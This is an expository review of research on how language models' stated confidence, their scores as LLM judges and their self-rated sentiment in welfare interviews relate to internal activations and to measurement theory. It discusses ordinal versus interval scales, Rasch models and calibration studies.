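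For patching, they first replaced the model's input for the answer with an average over other answers, which sent its confidence to the lowest class. Then they restored the original activations at the line break, in one layer only, while keeping the averaged input for the answer. At layer 25 this recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, while restoring the activations one token later recovered none. If confidence had fallen from 0.85 to 0.05, for example, recovering 24.3% of the loss would raise it to about 0.24. The line break therefore carries only part of the signal.

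In the swap experiment, researchers copied the line-break activations from a low-confidence answer into the prompt for a high-confidence answer, without changing the text. The stated confidence fell, and the opposite swap raised it. Both shifts were larger than those from swaps between answers with similar confidence, which measured the disruption caused by inserting activations from any other answer.

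Finally, the researchers used a shorter prompt that asks for a number from 0 to 9 and blocked some tokens from drawing on others. Blocking the final colon's access to the line break changed about 21% of the ratings, while blocking its access to the question and answer changed about 10%, no more than a control did. The model therefore seems to read a stored result instead of evaluating the answer again. With the longer prompt, blocking access to the line break had no effect, perhaps because the information could also travel through the roughly one hundred tokens of instructions in between.

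These experiments are strong evidence that a model's stated confidence is not merely the number that usually follows such a request. If it were, moving activations from one answer to another would not move the confidence with them.

The main pattern also appeared with a 0–100 scale, in the smaller Qwen2.5-7B and on mathematics problems, although the swap effect on MMLU was not statistically significant. Magistral Small, which reasons before answering, showed the same pattern in the patching and swap experiments. But replacing its line-break activations with an average had no effect, probably because its written reasoning carried the same information. Kumaran and colleagues did not test small changes in wording, so we don't know whether these alter the stored signal or only how the model turns it into a rating.

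### What the stored signal contains

Kumaran and colleagues tested whether the stored signal simply records how probable the answer's tokens were. They summarised those probabilities in six ways, including their average, their lowest value and the probability of the first token. Together, the summaries explained 10% of the variance in stated confidence, and adding the line-break activations at layer 40 explained another 38%. Steering at the last token before the answer, where the model picks its first answer token, did not change the stated confidence.

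Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model separately evaluates how well the answer fits the question. The signal could instead reflect how familiar the question is, since the experiment swapped activations between different questions. But a probe explained about 75% of the variance in stated confidence from the line break and only about 20% from the last token before the answer, when the model had already read the whole question. Much of the signal therefore appears only after the model answers. Swapping activations between a right and a wrong answer to the same question would test Kumaran and colleagues' conclusion more directly.

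If numbers and labels both reflect this stored signal, they should rank answers in much the same order. In the later study of whether models stand by their answers, Kumaran compared ratings from 0 to 100 with the ten labels. Across all four models, the rank correlation was between 0.36 and 0.51 on factual questions and between 0.03 and 0.46 on MMLU-Pro. For Gemma 3 27B, it was 0.38 and 0.03, respectively. Ties lower these correlations, but the results still suggest that much of the signal is lost or distorted when the model writes its rating.

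### Whether confidence drives behaviour

An internal signal is easier to accept as confidence if it also affects what the model does. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* tests this in four phases. Models first answered 1,000 four-option multiple-choice questions, then saw the same questions with a fifth option to abstain. Confidence from the first phase predicted abstention in the second, and its effect was about ten times as large as those of other predictors, such as the question's topic. Stated confidence improved the prediction even after the researchers accounted for token probabilities.

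In the third phase, the researchers steered Gemma 3 27B towards high confidence, which made it abstain less, and towards low confidence, which made it abstain more. However, they built the steering direction from questions that already included the option to abstain. The model gave that option an average probability of 0.27 in the low-confidence group and 0.12 in the high-confidence group. The direction may therefore partly represent a tendency to choose "abstain" rather than the confidence that leads to that choice.

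In the fourth phase, the researchers told models to answer only if their confidence exceeded a stated threshold, and varied that threshold. They conclude that models use their confidence to apply such thresholds. Wang, Zhou and colleagues, by contrast, found that models almost never abstained even when mistakes carried a high penalty, but those models had to work out the threshold themselves. A model needs only ordinal confidence to abstain more often as the threshold rises. One that treated a threshold of 70 as 60 and a threshold of 90 as 75 would still abstain more often at the higher threshold.

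### Being right and standing by an answer

A two-stage test by Kumaran provides evidence that stated confidence predicts whether a model will stand by an answer better than it predicts whether the answer is correct. In the first stage, the model answers a multiple-choice question and rates its confidence in response to a separate request. In the second stage, it receives the question and its answer again and decides whether to give the answer to a user or abstain. The model has no information about this decision during the first stage.

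The four models without extended reasoning were Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen3-235B. Each answered factual questions and MMLU-Pro questions. In all eight combinations of model and question set, the models abstained more often after wrong answers than after correct ones, by 3 to 22 percentage points, so the decision to abstain contained some information about correctness.

AUROC can also measure how well confidence predicts abstention, by comparing answers the model keeps with answers it withholds. The gap in the table is the AUROC for abstention minus the AUROC for correctness.

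| Measure of confidence | AUROC for correctness | Range of gaps | Median gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten labels | 0.53 to 0.65 | 0.05 to 0.26 | 0.13 |
| Number from 0 to 100 | 0.50 to 0.68 | −0.05 to 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Calibrated token probability | 0.62 to 0.80 | −0.06 to 0.14 | 0.02 |

The median for the 0–100 numbers leaves out Gemma 4 on MMLU-Pro, which gave 100 in 292 of its 296 readable ratings. Token probabilities identified correct answers better, and they predicted abstention about as well as they predicted correctness. Stated confidence usually predicted abstention better.

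The second-stage prompt included a warning that some questions had no correct option and that it was "better to be safe than sorry". Without it, GPT-4o abstained on 35% of the factual questions instead of 72%, but the median gap for the labels across all eight combinations was still 0.16. Among the models that reason before answering, the gap was positive in 15 of 16 combinations, again with a median of 0.16.

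### The threshold explanation

A gap of this size can arise even when stated confidence measures only the chance of being correct. In the simulation from *Calibration Is Not Enough*, confidence equals each question's exact chance of a right answer, yet AUROC for correctness is only 0.83. If a model with such confidence abstained whenever that chance was below 0.5, AUROC for abstention would be 1, leaving a gap of 0.17.

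To test for this problem, Kumaran fits a straight line that predicts stated confidence from token probability, then subtracts the prediction from each rating to get a residual. Kumaran argues that if stated confidence is only a noisy estimate of correctness, the residual should be noise and should predict neither correctness nor abstention.

After Kumaran removed the part of the confidence labels that token probability could predict, the residual still predicted abstention in all eight combinations, with a median AUROC of 0.64. Its median AUROC for correctness was 0.49, about chance. When Kumaran instead removed the part of token probability that the labels could predict, the residual had a median AUROC of 0.69 for correctness and 0.63 for abstention. Kumaran concludes that stated confidence contains a separate component that reflects the model's readiness to commit to an answer.

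But the test doesn't fully rule out the threshold explanation. Suppose two answers each have a 60% chance of being right, but the model estimates 70% for the first and 50% for the second. If it abstains below 60%, it will give the first answer and withhold the second. The errors in its estimates, +10 and −10 points, predict this decision but not which answer is right. A model that uses the same mistaken estimate for its rating and its decision would therefore produce the pattern Kumaran found.

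The result rules out noise that enters only when the model writes the number, because such noise could not affect a decision made in a separate request. Something must influence both the rating and the decision, and it has little to do with correctness beyond what token probability already captures. It could be a readiness to commit or a mistaken estimate of the model's chances of being right. In either case, the number predicts what the model will do better than it predicts whether the model is right.

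Kumaran also looked for the later decision in Gemma 4's activations just after it answered, before it saw the option to abstain. A probe predicted the decision with an AUROC of 0.94, while a probe for correctness reached only 0.66. The answers formed two groups along the decision probe's direction, with few answers in between. The smaller group contained 15.7% of the answers, close to the model's abstention rate of 15.3%.

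Two separate groups look more like a yes-or-no decision than a scale with many degrees. But a probe trained to separate answers the model keeps from answers it withholds will tend to find a direction along which the two are far apart, so a more graded signal could exist along other directions.

Kumaran then took the direction for stated confidence, removed the part it shared with token probability, and used the rest to steer Gemma 4. Steering towards low confidence increased abstention. Steering towards high confidence reduced it only slightly, perhaps because the model already rarely abstained. The direction came from activations recorded before the model saw the option to abstain, which avoids the main weakness of the earlier steering experiment.

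### Components that inflate confidence

*Wired for Overconfidence* examines a more specific failure, high confidence in wrong answers, in two models with about 3 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. The paper selects wrong answers that the models rated highly, keeping only cases where the confidence fell sharply when the correct answer was substituted. It measures the models' preference for high ratings as the average logit (the score before softmax) of the numbers from 70 to 99 minus the average logit of the numbers from 0 to 30.

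Removing 3,000 connections between components, less than 0.6% of each model's total, reduced this preference by 74% to 79%. The most important components were mainly in the middle and later layers and were largely the same across three sets of questions. In Qwen, only three of the top ten were also among the components most important for retrieving the answer itself.

To test whether these components respond to an answer's correctness, the paper tried other replacements for Qwen's wrong answers. The preference for high ratings fell by 8.5 points with the correct answer, 8.2 with another correct name for the same thing, 7.7 with a plausible wrong answer, and 8.7 with an unrelated phrase of similar length. The model was confident in its own answer, and replacing that answer lowered its confidence by about the same amount whether or not the replacement was correct.

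The selection of cases limits this result. The paper kept only wrong answers for which substituting the correct answer lowered confidence. This guaranteed the drop for correct replacements, but not the similar drops for wrong ones. In cases where the correct answer raised confidence, none of the ten most important components were the same as in the selected cases. The result explains one source of overconfidence in small models, but it doesn't explain everything that affects their ratings.

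Weakening the identified components improved calibration. On a set of factual questions, a moderate intervention reduced Llama's ECE from 0.570 to 0.063, with a Brier score of 0.146. A slightly stronger one reduced ECE to 0.020 but raised the Brier score to 0.161. The stronger intervention brought the ratings closer to the model's accuracy on average, but it also removed some of the difference between ratings for right and wrong answers. So these components seem to carry useful information as well as inflating the ratings.

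### Separate directions for accuracy and confidence

If a model's stated confidence reported its chance of being right, the activations that predict one should be closely related to those that predict the other. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, tested this in models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They had each model answer every question 50 times and fitted a probe to predict its accuracy from activations at the end of the prompt. In a separate request, they asked the model to rate its confidence that it could answer the question, without answering it, and fitted a second probe to those ratings.

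In Qwen2.5-7B, the probes explained up to 55% of the variance in accuracy and 85% of the variance in stated confidence on new questions. But the two probes' directions were almost unrelated. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite directions, stayed below 0.04 in every layer. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has information about its accuracy but doesn't use it when stating its confidence.

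*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about a model that forecasts events. Probes recovered a well-calibrated confidence signal from the model's activations, but its stated probabilities distorted that signal. The paper attributes overconfidence more to how the model reports its confidence than to its internal estimate.

That description may overstate what the model computes. Researchers fit probes using the correct results, so a probe can learn to combine information that the model never combines. Kumaran and colleagues could read confidence from several places in the prompt where steering had no effect, so information can be present without influencing the rating. Directions at right angles don't prove that two quantities are unrelated either, because activations along different directions can rise and fall together. Miao and Ungar also compared sets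 of ten directions for each quantity and found them nearly as far apart as random sets.

The size of the separation also depends on the method and the prompt. When Miao and Ungar compared average activations instead of probes, the similarity between the directions for confidence and accuracy reached 0.26. With a prompt that asked the model to rate its confidence and then solve the problem, the similarity fell as low as −0.63. They attribute this reversal to interference from reasoning. But the prompt asks for the rating first, and the activations come from the end of the prompt, before the model has started reasoning. The reversal must therefore come from the change in the request.

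Larger models that have already answered may be different. Kumaran found similarities of 0.35 to 0.48 between the steering directions for stated confidence and token probability in Gemma 4, and a similarity of about 0.80 in one layer of Gemma 3. Token probability predicted correctness better than stated confidence did in these models, so the overlap suggests their stated confidence draws on some of the same evidence.

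### Whether equal changes inside produce equal steps

Steering can change stated confidence by degrees, which might seem to support a cardinal reading. Miao and Ungar added a confidence direction to models' activations at evenly spaced strengths and recorded the average rating at each. They describe the relationship between steering strength and average rating as approximately linear. The table shows results for two base models rating their confidence on mathematics problems and for two instruction-tuned models steered with directions from the corresponding base models.

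| Steering strength | Llama-3.1-8B, base | Mistral-7B, base | Llama-3.1-8B, tuned | Qwen2.5-7B, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.75 | 18 | 23 | 11 | 39 |
| −0.50 | 29 | 51 | 39 | 76 |
| −0.25 | 37 | 57 | 86 | 87 |
| 0 | 45 | 65 | 88 | 88 |
| 0.25 | 55 | 65 | 92 | 90 |
| 0.50 | 71 | 89 | 94 | 94 |
| 0.75 | 86 | 99 | 96 | 99 |

All four columns increase or stay level from top to bottom, as an ordinal reading requires. The steps are fairly even for the base Llama model, at 8 to 16 points each, but range from 0 to 28 points for Mistral. The tuned Llama model jumps from 39 to 86 in one step and then gains only 10 points over the next four. Converting its averages to log-odds doesn't make the steps even, since the largest is still about 13 times the smallest. Using a direction from a different version of the model may explain part of this unevenness.

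Even equal steps would not establish an interval scale. The table shows averages, and an average can rise smoothly while the model switches between only a few numbers. If it writes either 20 or 90, for example, its average rises from 48 to 55 when the share of 90s rises from 40% to 50%. Also, steering strength measures how much the researcher changes the activations, and equal changes may not add equal amounts of confidence. The same problem arises when researchers steer a model's ratings of its own mood.

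Kumaran and colleagues also say that averaging the activations for high and low confidence doesn't represent medium confidence, just as averaging the representations of "brilliant" and "terrible" doesn't produce "mediocre". If the internal scale were evenly spaced and ran in a straight line, the halfway point should mean medium confidence. They offer this as an analogy, however, and did not measure what the averaged activations represent.

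Miao and Ungar's method for improving calibration requires only that stronger steering gives higher ratings, not that the ratings rise in equal steps. They used the accuracy probe to estimate how often a model would answer each question correctly, then looked up the steering strength at which the model's average rating matched that estimate. This reduced ECE from 0.15 to 0.04 for Llama, from 0.35 to 0.03 for Mistral and from 0.36 to 0.11 for Qwen. The probabilities came from the probe, which the researchers had fitted to the models' actual success rates, and steering only made the models write them.

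Conjoint measurement could provide a better test of the spacing. Researchers could vary both the steering strength and the amount of evidence in the prompt, then check whether a given increase in steering always makes up for the same loss of evidence. If the trade-offs met the conditions for an interval scale, researchers could compare the gaps between levels of confidence without relying on the numbers the model writes. To show that those levels also represent the chance of being correct, they would still need to compare the levels with how often the answers are right.

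## Scores models give when they judge text

Researchers can check a stated confidence against how often the answers are right, but there is no such frequency to check a score for a summary's quality against. They usually compare these scores with scores from people, which raise the same questions about order and spacing. Leaderboards still rank systems by the average scores of LLM judges, as if the steps between scores were equal.

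### Good order, wrong distances

Quality scores cluster on a few values, much as confidence ratings do. When Licht and colleagues asked models to score political texts from 1 to 9, Llama-3.3-70B gave most of the 935 campaign advertisements either a 1 or an 8 for negativity. Other models' scores clustered on different values, and even models from the same family often agreed only moderately.

Licht and colleagues offer some support for the frequency account of round numbers. In Dolma, a public collection of training text, "25 percent" appears about 5 million times, compared with about 1 million times for "24 percent" or "26 percent". But these counts don't explain a preference for 1 and 8.

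The models' scores were compared with reference scores from a Bradley–Terry model, fitted to thousands of judgements in which people had picked the more negative of two advertisements. Without example ratings in the prompt, Qwen-2.5-72B's probability-weighted scores had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the reference scores, and Llama-3.3-70B's had 0.89. But on a scale from 0 to 1, Qwen's typical error was 0.13 and Llama's was 0.29. Llama usually put so much probability on one number that weighting by probability hardly smoothed its scores.

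Either model would work for sorting the advertisements, but Llama would be a poor choice for measuring how much more negative one is than another. The reference is also open to question, because its spacing depends on the Bradley–Terry formula.

### Changing the judge's scale

In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), twelve graduate students and six models scored 150 items from six benchmarks, each on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. Everyone could use fractions, so the study compares the ranges of the scales rather than the number of options they offer.

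The table shows the intraclass correlation between the students' average score and the models' average score, which is 1 when the two sets of scores are identical. Unlike a rank correlation, it falls if one group scores higher or spreads its scores more widely, even when both groups put the items in the same order.

| Task | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six together | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
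| Similarity of two sentences | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 |
| Toxicity | 0.862 | 0.832 | 0.834 |
| Moral choices | 0.891 | 0.843 | 0.857 |
| Summaries | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 |
| Truthfulness | 0.565 | 0.404 | 0.476 |
| Open-ended conversation | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |

The 0–5 scale does best overall, but its lead over 0–100 is only 0.013, and each of the other scales is best on one task. The weak result for 0–10 may be partly due to the human raters. Agreement among the six male students fell from 0.904 on 0–5 to 0.836 on 0–10, and their agreement with the models fell from 0.839 to 0.751. The six female students agreed with each other equally well on both scales, and their agreement with the models fell only from 0.831 to 0.805.

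Agreement depends far more on the task than on the scale. Agreement on summaries, truthfulness and conversation is much lower than the combined figures, and these tasks are closer to the open-ended judgements people most often use LLM judges for.

Li, Zhao and colleagues also converted each model's scores to a common range and compared them across the three scales. The average intraclass correlation was 0.958 for moral choices but 0.740 for conversation, where the small model Mistral-7B reached only 0.479. The models sampled their answers at random, so some of this disagreement would probably appear even if they used the same scale three times.

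Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, had GPT-5-mini score the same responses on thirteen scales, including some with more unusual ranges, and converted every score to 0–100. On the other twelve scales, 14.2% of scores differed from the same response's 0–5 score by more than 10 points, and 5.7% by more than 20. Scores differed more often for writing and other tasks that require judgement than for mathematics and other tasks with checkable answers.

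Random variation probably also accounts for part of this. With a scale from 0.74 to 1.48, 28.8% of scores on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, moved by more than 10 points in the paper's main comparison, while 13.8% did in a follow-up experiment with the same range and benchmark.

Variation of that size can't explain the largest effect. On a scale from 6.0 to 7.0, an average of 16.0% of scores moved by more than 10 points, but on a scale from 6.2 to 7.2 the figure was 81.5%. A judge that writes 7 for an excellent answer gives it full marks on the first scale and only

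$$\frac{7 - 6.2}{7.2 - 6.2} = 80\%$$

on the second. On a scale from 1.3 to 2.04, writing 2 would cost an excellent answer only about 5 points, and there the figure was 12.1%. The pattern fits a judge that rounds its top score to a familiar number, which is the failure that unusual ranges also produced in confidence ratings.

### Strict and lenient judges

Judges can also agree about order while using different parts of the same scale. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), twelve models marked the same 977 essays from ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, on its scale from 0 to 1,000. On average, Llama 3.3 70B gave 30 points more than human markers, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave 189 fewer. Yet all twelve models' marks correlated similarly with the human marks, at between 0.47 and 0.56.

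This difference doesn't affect a correlation, because adding or subtracting a fixed number of points from every score leaves the correlation unchanged. The difference is harmless if one judge marks every essay. But if Llama marked one school's essays and Sonnet marked another's, the first school's average would be 219 points higher even if the essays were equally good.

An average can also look right when individual scores are wrong. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compared model ratings of toxicity with human ratings across many combinations of model and prompt. On a 1–7 scale, the average rating was more than 0.2 points too high or too low for only 20% of the combinations, but the typical error was above half a point for 97%. Errors in opposite directions mostly cancelled out. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) therefore recommends reporting a judge's average bias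 and the spread of its scores separately from how well it orders items.

### The many-facet Rasch model

Psychologists have a statistical model that separates a judge's strictness from the quality of what it judges. The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch developed the original for test questions, and the many-facet version adds a term for the judge. It gives the log-odds that a judge picks score $k$ over the score just below it:

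$$\ln\frac{P(X = k)}{P(X = k-1)} = \theta_n - \delta_i - \alpha_j - \tau_k$$

- $\theta_n$ is the quality of text $n$. Better texts are more likely to get the higher of the two scores.
- $\delta_i$ is the difficulty of item $i$, which may be a task or one question on a rating form. High scores are harder to get on a difficult item.
- $\alpha_j$ is the severity of judge $j$. A stricter judge gives lower scores to the same text.
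- $\tau_k$ is the threshold for score $k$. When difficulty and severity are both 0, a text with quality $\tau_k$ is equally likely to get $k$ or $k-1$.

The data determine the thresholds, which need not be equally spaced. Suppose scores run from 0 to 3, the thresholds are −2, −1.5 and 1.5, and difficulty and severity are 0.

| Score | Quality at which it is the likeliest score | Width |
|---|---|---|
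| 0 | below −2 | no limit |
| 1 | −2 to −1.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | −1.5 to 1.5 | 3 |
| 3 | above 1.5 | no limit |

A text just inside the range for 1 has to improve by slightly more than half a unit to reach the range for 2, while a text just inside the range for 2 has to improve by three units to reach the range for 3. The steps from 1 to 2 and from 2 to 3 therefore stand for different amounts of quality.

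The average score is uneven in the same way. Improving a text's quality from −2 to −1 raises its average score by 0.63 points, from 0.86 to 1.49, while improving it from 0 to 1 raises the score by only 0.35, from 1.96 to 2.31. A judge whose severity is 1 instead of 0 would take 0.63 points off a text of quality −1 but 0.35 off a text of quality 1, so adding a fixed number of points to its scores would not correct both.

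Unequal steps can also put systems in the wrong order. Suppose system A writes two texts with qualities −2 and 2, and system B writes two texts that each have quality −0.2. A's average quality is 0, which is higher than B's −0.2. But with the thresholds above, A's average score is 1.73 and B's is 1.88. Scoring the texts more times would make these averages more precise, but B would still score higher. The earlier reversal came from relabelling the scores, whereas this one comes from a judge that follows the model exactly.

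*Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* takes its warning about such inversions from earlier statistical work by Liddell and Kruschke. Its own test doesn't show how often they occur on leaderboards. On MT-Bench, a set of conversations judged by GPT-4, its corrected ranking had a Kendall correlation of 0.80 with the uncorrected one, so about one pair of systems in ten changed order. But the correction adjusted for the order in which the judge saw the answers, their length and the judge's bias toward models from its own family, not for unequal steps between scores.

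### Nine models rating hate speech

*Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) applies the many-facet model to real ratings. Nine language models rated 5,990 social media comments on ten questions, such as whether a comment insults a group or calls for violence against it. Nine of the questions had five possible responses and one had three. Thousands of people had already rated comments on the same form, so the researchers could build a scale from the models' ratings and compare it with one built from people's ratings.

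The two scales put the comments in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.916. Sachdeva and Boudol had merged some responses in both sets of ratings to make the scales comparable, leaving only two options for five of the ten questions. The correlation is therefore weak evidence about whether models and people use the full range of responses in the same way.

The spacing matched less well. The questions about respect, attacks and insults were about as far apart on the models' scale as on people's. The questions about dehumanizing language, violence and genocide were much further apart on the models' scale, and the models endorsed these questions only for more extreme comments. The same gap between two comments near the top could therefore mean different things on the two scales, even though both rank the comments alike.

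With all the original responses restored, the thresholds were in the expected order for sentiment, respect, humiliation and attacks. The questions about insults and status each had one pair of thresholds in the wrong order, and the thresholds for dehumanizing language, violence and genocide had no clear order. If the threshold for "agree" lies above the threshold for "strongly agree", then "agree" is never the most likely response, however hateful the comment is. "Agree" then doesn't mark a separate level on the scale, and merging it with a neighbouring response may be the best remedy.

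Even when thresholds are disordered, the average rating under the statistical model still rises with hatefulness, so the ratings can still be read as ordinal, but not as five evenly spaced steps. Measuring agreement between judges wouldn't have revealed this problem, since the nine language models agreed fairly well about violence, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.758 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give). People had similar trouble with the genocide question, which the makers of the original form reduced to two options.

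In this study, a judge with low severity readily calls comments hateful. All nine models had lower severity than the median person. GPT-5.4 was closest, at −0.18, while GPT-OSS 120B was at −0.76 and Llama 3.3 70B was lower still. The gap of 0.58 between GPT-5.4 and GPT-OSS means that, for any two neighbouring responses, GPT-OSS's odds of picking the more hateful one are about 1.8 times those of GPT-5.4.

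Severity also depended on the order of the questions. Asking the ten questions in reverse made most of the models less likely to pick the more hateful response, and for GPT-OSS the odds changed by a factor of 1.84. That change is as large as the difference between GPT-OSS and GPT-5.4, so a severity estimate applies only to the combination of judge and prompt.

Many applications of the model also assume that judges share thresholds. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits separate models to human and LLM ratings of summaries, so thresholds can differ between the two groups, but it assumes they are the same for every judge within a group. The bunching that Licht and colleagues found makes this doubtful for LLM judges, because a model that mostly writes 1 and 8 can't have the same thresholds as one that uses the middle of the scale.

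### Reliability across small changes to the prompt

The graded response model, another model from test theory, lets the thresholds differ. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, use it to check whether seven judges score consistently when the prompt contains a typing error, extra line breaks or a few synonyms. The probability that a text gets a score of at least $k$ under prompt $p$ is

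$$P(Y \geq k) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_p(\theta - b_{pk})}}$$

where $\theta$ is the quality of the text, $b_{pk}$ is the quality at which the judge has an even chance of giving at least $k$, and $a_p$ sets how sharply the probability rises around that point. Each version of the prompt has its own thresholds, but a text has the same quality under all of them. The model requires the thresholds to be in order, so it can't discover disordered ones as the Rasch model can.

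Choi and colleagues set two standards. First, texts that get the same score should vary in estimated quality by a similar amount under every version of the prompt, with a relative variation of at most 0.10. Second, differences between texts, rather than uncertainty in the estimates, should account for at least 70% of the variance in estimated quality. GPT-4o met both standards for three of four aspects of news summaries, but no judge met both for every task.

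The second standard measures whether a judge's repeated scores agree with each other, not whether they are accurate. When the judges rated images, 80% to 96% of the variance in their scores was consistent across repeated ratings, but the scores had almost no correlation with people's. When they rated text, the correlations were mostly between 0.2 and 0.5.

The estimates were more reliable on a 5-point scale than on a 3-point scale, but a 7-point scale gave no consistent further improvement across judges and aspects. When GPT-4o rated how natural a conversation sounded, for example, reliability rose from 0.57 on the 3-point scale to 0.95 on the 5-point scale and stayed there on the 7-point scale. Some of the initial gain is expected, because a 3-point scale can sort texts into only three groups, however consistent the judge is.

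Choi and colleagues also compared the estimated quality of the texts with the highest and lowest scores. The gap was usually wider for models than for people, and for one image task it was 4.4 times as wide for GPT-4o. They interpret this as models perceiving a wider range of quality. But their statistical model assumes that quality has a standard deviation of 1 for every judge, so the ratio doesn't compare amounts of quality on a shared scale. A judge that saves its top and bottom scores for a few exceptional cases would also show a wide gap.

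### Whether a good fit shows that quality is a quantity

These models turn ordinal scores into estimates with equal units. In *Item Response Models, Pathological Science and the Shape of Error* (2004), the psychologist Joel Michell argues that the equal units come from an assumption about random error, not from the attribute itself, and that a good fit is therefore not enough to show that the scale is cardinal.

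If a judge always gives a text a 3 when its quality is above some threshold and a 2 when it is just below, the scores show only which texts are above the threshold. If the judge's scores vary between attempts, the share of 3s also shows how far above the threshold a text is, but only if the shape of the error is known. For example, a judge choosing between 2 and 3 might give three texts a 3 in 73.1%, 95.3% and 99.75% of attempts. The Rasch model, which uses a logistic curve, places them 1, 3 and 6 units above the threshold, so the gap between the second and third texts is one and a half times the gap between the first and second. A normal curve puts the texts in the same order but places them at about 0.62, 1.67 and 2.81, which makes the two gaps nearly equal.

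Michell also cites cases in which a model fitted even though the attribute was only ordinal. In one, Michell built a set of attitude statements that were ordered but had no further structure, and the responses fitted a related measurement model almost perfectly. A good fit is also weaker evidence when researchers have removed questions that fit badly, as they often do, or merged response options until their thresholds fell into order.

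Borsboom and Mellenbergh (2004), in *Why Psychometrics is not Pathological*, had defended the models against an earlier version of this charge. They regard the Rasch model as conjoint measurement with random error added, because it adds quality, difficulty and severity together. Researchers test such models against data and often reject them. These tests can't separately check the assumption that the attribute is quantitative, but Borsboom and Mellenbergh reply that no scientific hypothesis can be tested alone. Michell answers that textbooks attribute poor fit to everything except that assumption.

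Followers of Rasch have given conflicting replies. *Promoting the Rasch Model* treats a good fit as the discovery of quantity in the data, which is the inference Michell rejects. In *Rasch Forum Exchange about "Quantitative Attributes"* (Ward and Linacre, 2013), Linacre says that the attribute only has to be ordinal, because people always construct quantities by applying a rule, as they did when they agreed on the metre. This avoids Michell's objection by giving up the claim that equal units already existed in the attribute.

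Graves (2003), in *In Pursuit of Rasch Measurement*, accepts much of Michell's argument and adds that, with enough data, any exact model will fail a test of fit. Graves suggests treating quality as a quantity in an idealised model, much as a physicist might describe a piano string as a pure sine wave, and asking how much of the data the model explains. Michell (2014), in *The Rasch paradox, conjoint measurement, and psychometrics*, by contrast sketches an argument that the attributes psychological tests assess have a feature incompatible with quantity.

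For an LLM judge, the reply from Linacre or Graves is enough to justify correcting for severity or predicting the next score. It doesn't justify saying that one summary is better than another by twice as much as a third is. That would need a test that mere order could fail. Conjoint measurement supplies one, called double cancellation. Take texts $a$, $b$ and $c$ and judges $x$, $y$ and $z$, and write $ax$ for the average score that judge $x$ gives text $a$. If quality and leniency add up, then

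$$ay \geq bx \ \text{ and } \ bz \geq cy \quad \text{together require} \quad az \geq cx.$$

The hate-speech study gives some reason to doubt that a judge's severity simply adds to the other terms. When Sachdeva and Boudol allowed each model's severity to vary from question to question, it differed significantly from the model's overall severity in 30 of the 90 combinations of model and question. The models applied the label "hate speech" more readily than expected and were mostly less likely to say that a comment dehumanized people or called for violence. These departures weaken the case for equal units that rests on the fit of an additive model, but they don't prove that hatefulness is only ordinal. As Borsboom and Mellenbergh point out, an attribute could be quantitative even if judges' responses to it aren't additive.

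## Ratings models give of their own states

People can check a model's score for an essay by scoring the essay themselves, but nobody can supply the correct rating for the model's own mood, and no later event will show whether its rating was right. Mood ratings therefore can't be tested for calibration, which is the strongest argument for reading stated confidence as a cardinal measure. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, still collects such ratings and publishes them in its system cards, the long reports that accompany new models, as part of assessing whether the models might have a welfare that matters.

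### Anthropic's welfare interviews

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one underlying model, describes automated interviews in which Claude Opus 4.8 asked Mythos 5 about its circumstances. The interviews started from 41 questions on subjects such as consciousness, the ability to end conversations and the retirement of old models. Anthropic ran about 40 interviews per question and had the interviewer vary its style, persona and follow-up questions. When a question concerned a potentially bad aspect of its situation, Mythos 5 also rated its overall sentiment from 1 (highly negative) to 7 (highly positive), with 4 as neutral.

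Mythos 5's ratings averaged 4.51, about halfway between neutral and mildly positive. This was the highest average among the models Anthropic compared, though Anthropic describes the differences among recent models as small.

The same model's average can differ between cards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 used 33 questions and had Opus 4.7 conduct the interviews. The table also includes figures from the Opus 4.7 card, as given in the blog post *I Read All 232 Pages of the Opus 4.7 System Card*. A dash marks a figure that is not available here.

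| Model rated | Opus 4.7 card | Opus 4.8 card | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 3.98 | – | 4.43 |
| Opus 4.7 | 4.49 | 4.60 | – |
| Opus 4.8 | – | 4.44 | 4.38 |
| Mythos 5 | – | – | 4.51 |

Mythos Preview's average rating rose by 0.45 points between two cards, from just below neutral to clearly above it. In the latest card, Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 differ by only 0.13 points. Anthropic changed the questions between the two cards, so averages from different cards are not comparable, and even whether a model's average is above or below neutral can depend on what the interviewer asks.

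A model's rating can also depend on how the interviewer asks. Anthropic told some interviewers to lead the model towards positive answers and others to lead it towards negative ones. Mythos 5's average rating differed by 0.85 points between the two groups. In Opus 4.8's system card, the difference was 0.35 points for Opus 4.8 and above 0.9 for every earlier model.

Comparing averages within one card avoids the problem of questions changing between cards, but it still treats the seven points as evenly spaced. If the steps are uneven, two averages a tenth of a point apart, like those of recent Claude models, could change order. The ratings also cover little of the scale. In the card for Mythos Preview, most ratings for particular topics were between 3 and 5, as hugobowne notes in *Model Welfare*.

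### How Anthropic interprets the ratings

Anthropic writes in the Opus 4.8 card that it is still far from able to vouch for the reliability of any model's self-reports. In the Mythos 5 card, it places more confidence in the direction of a result, in comparisons between models, and in cases where independent evaluations agree.

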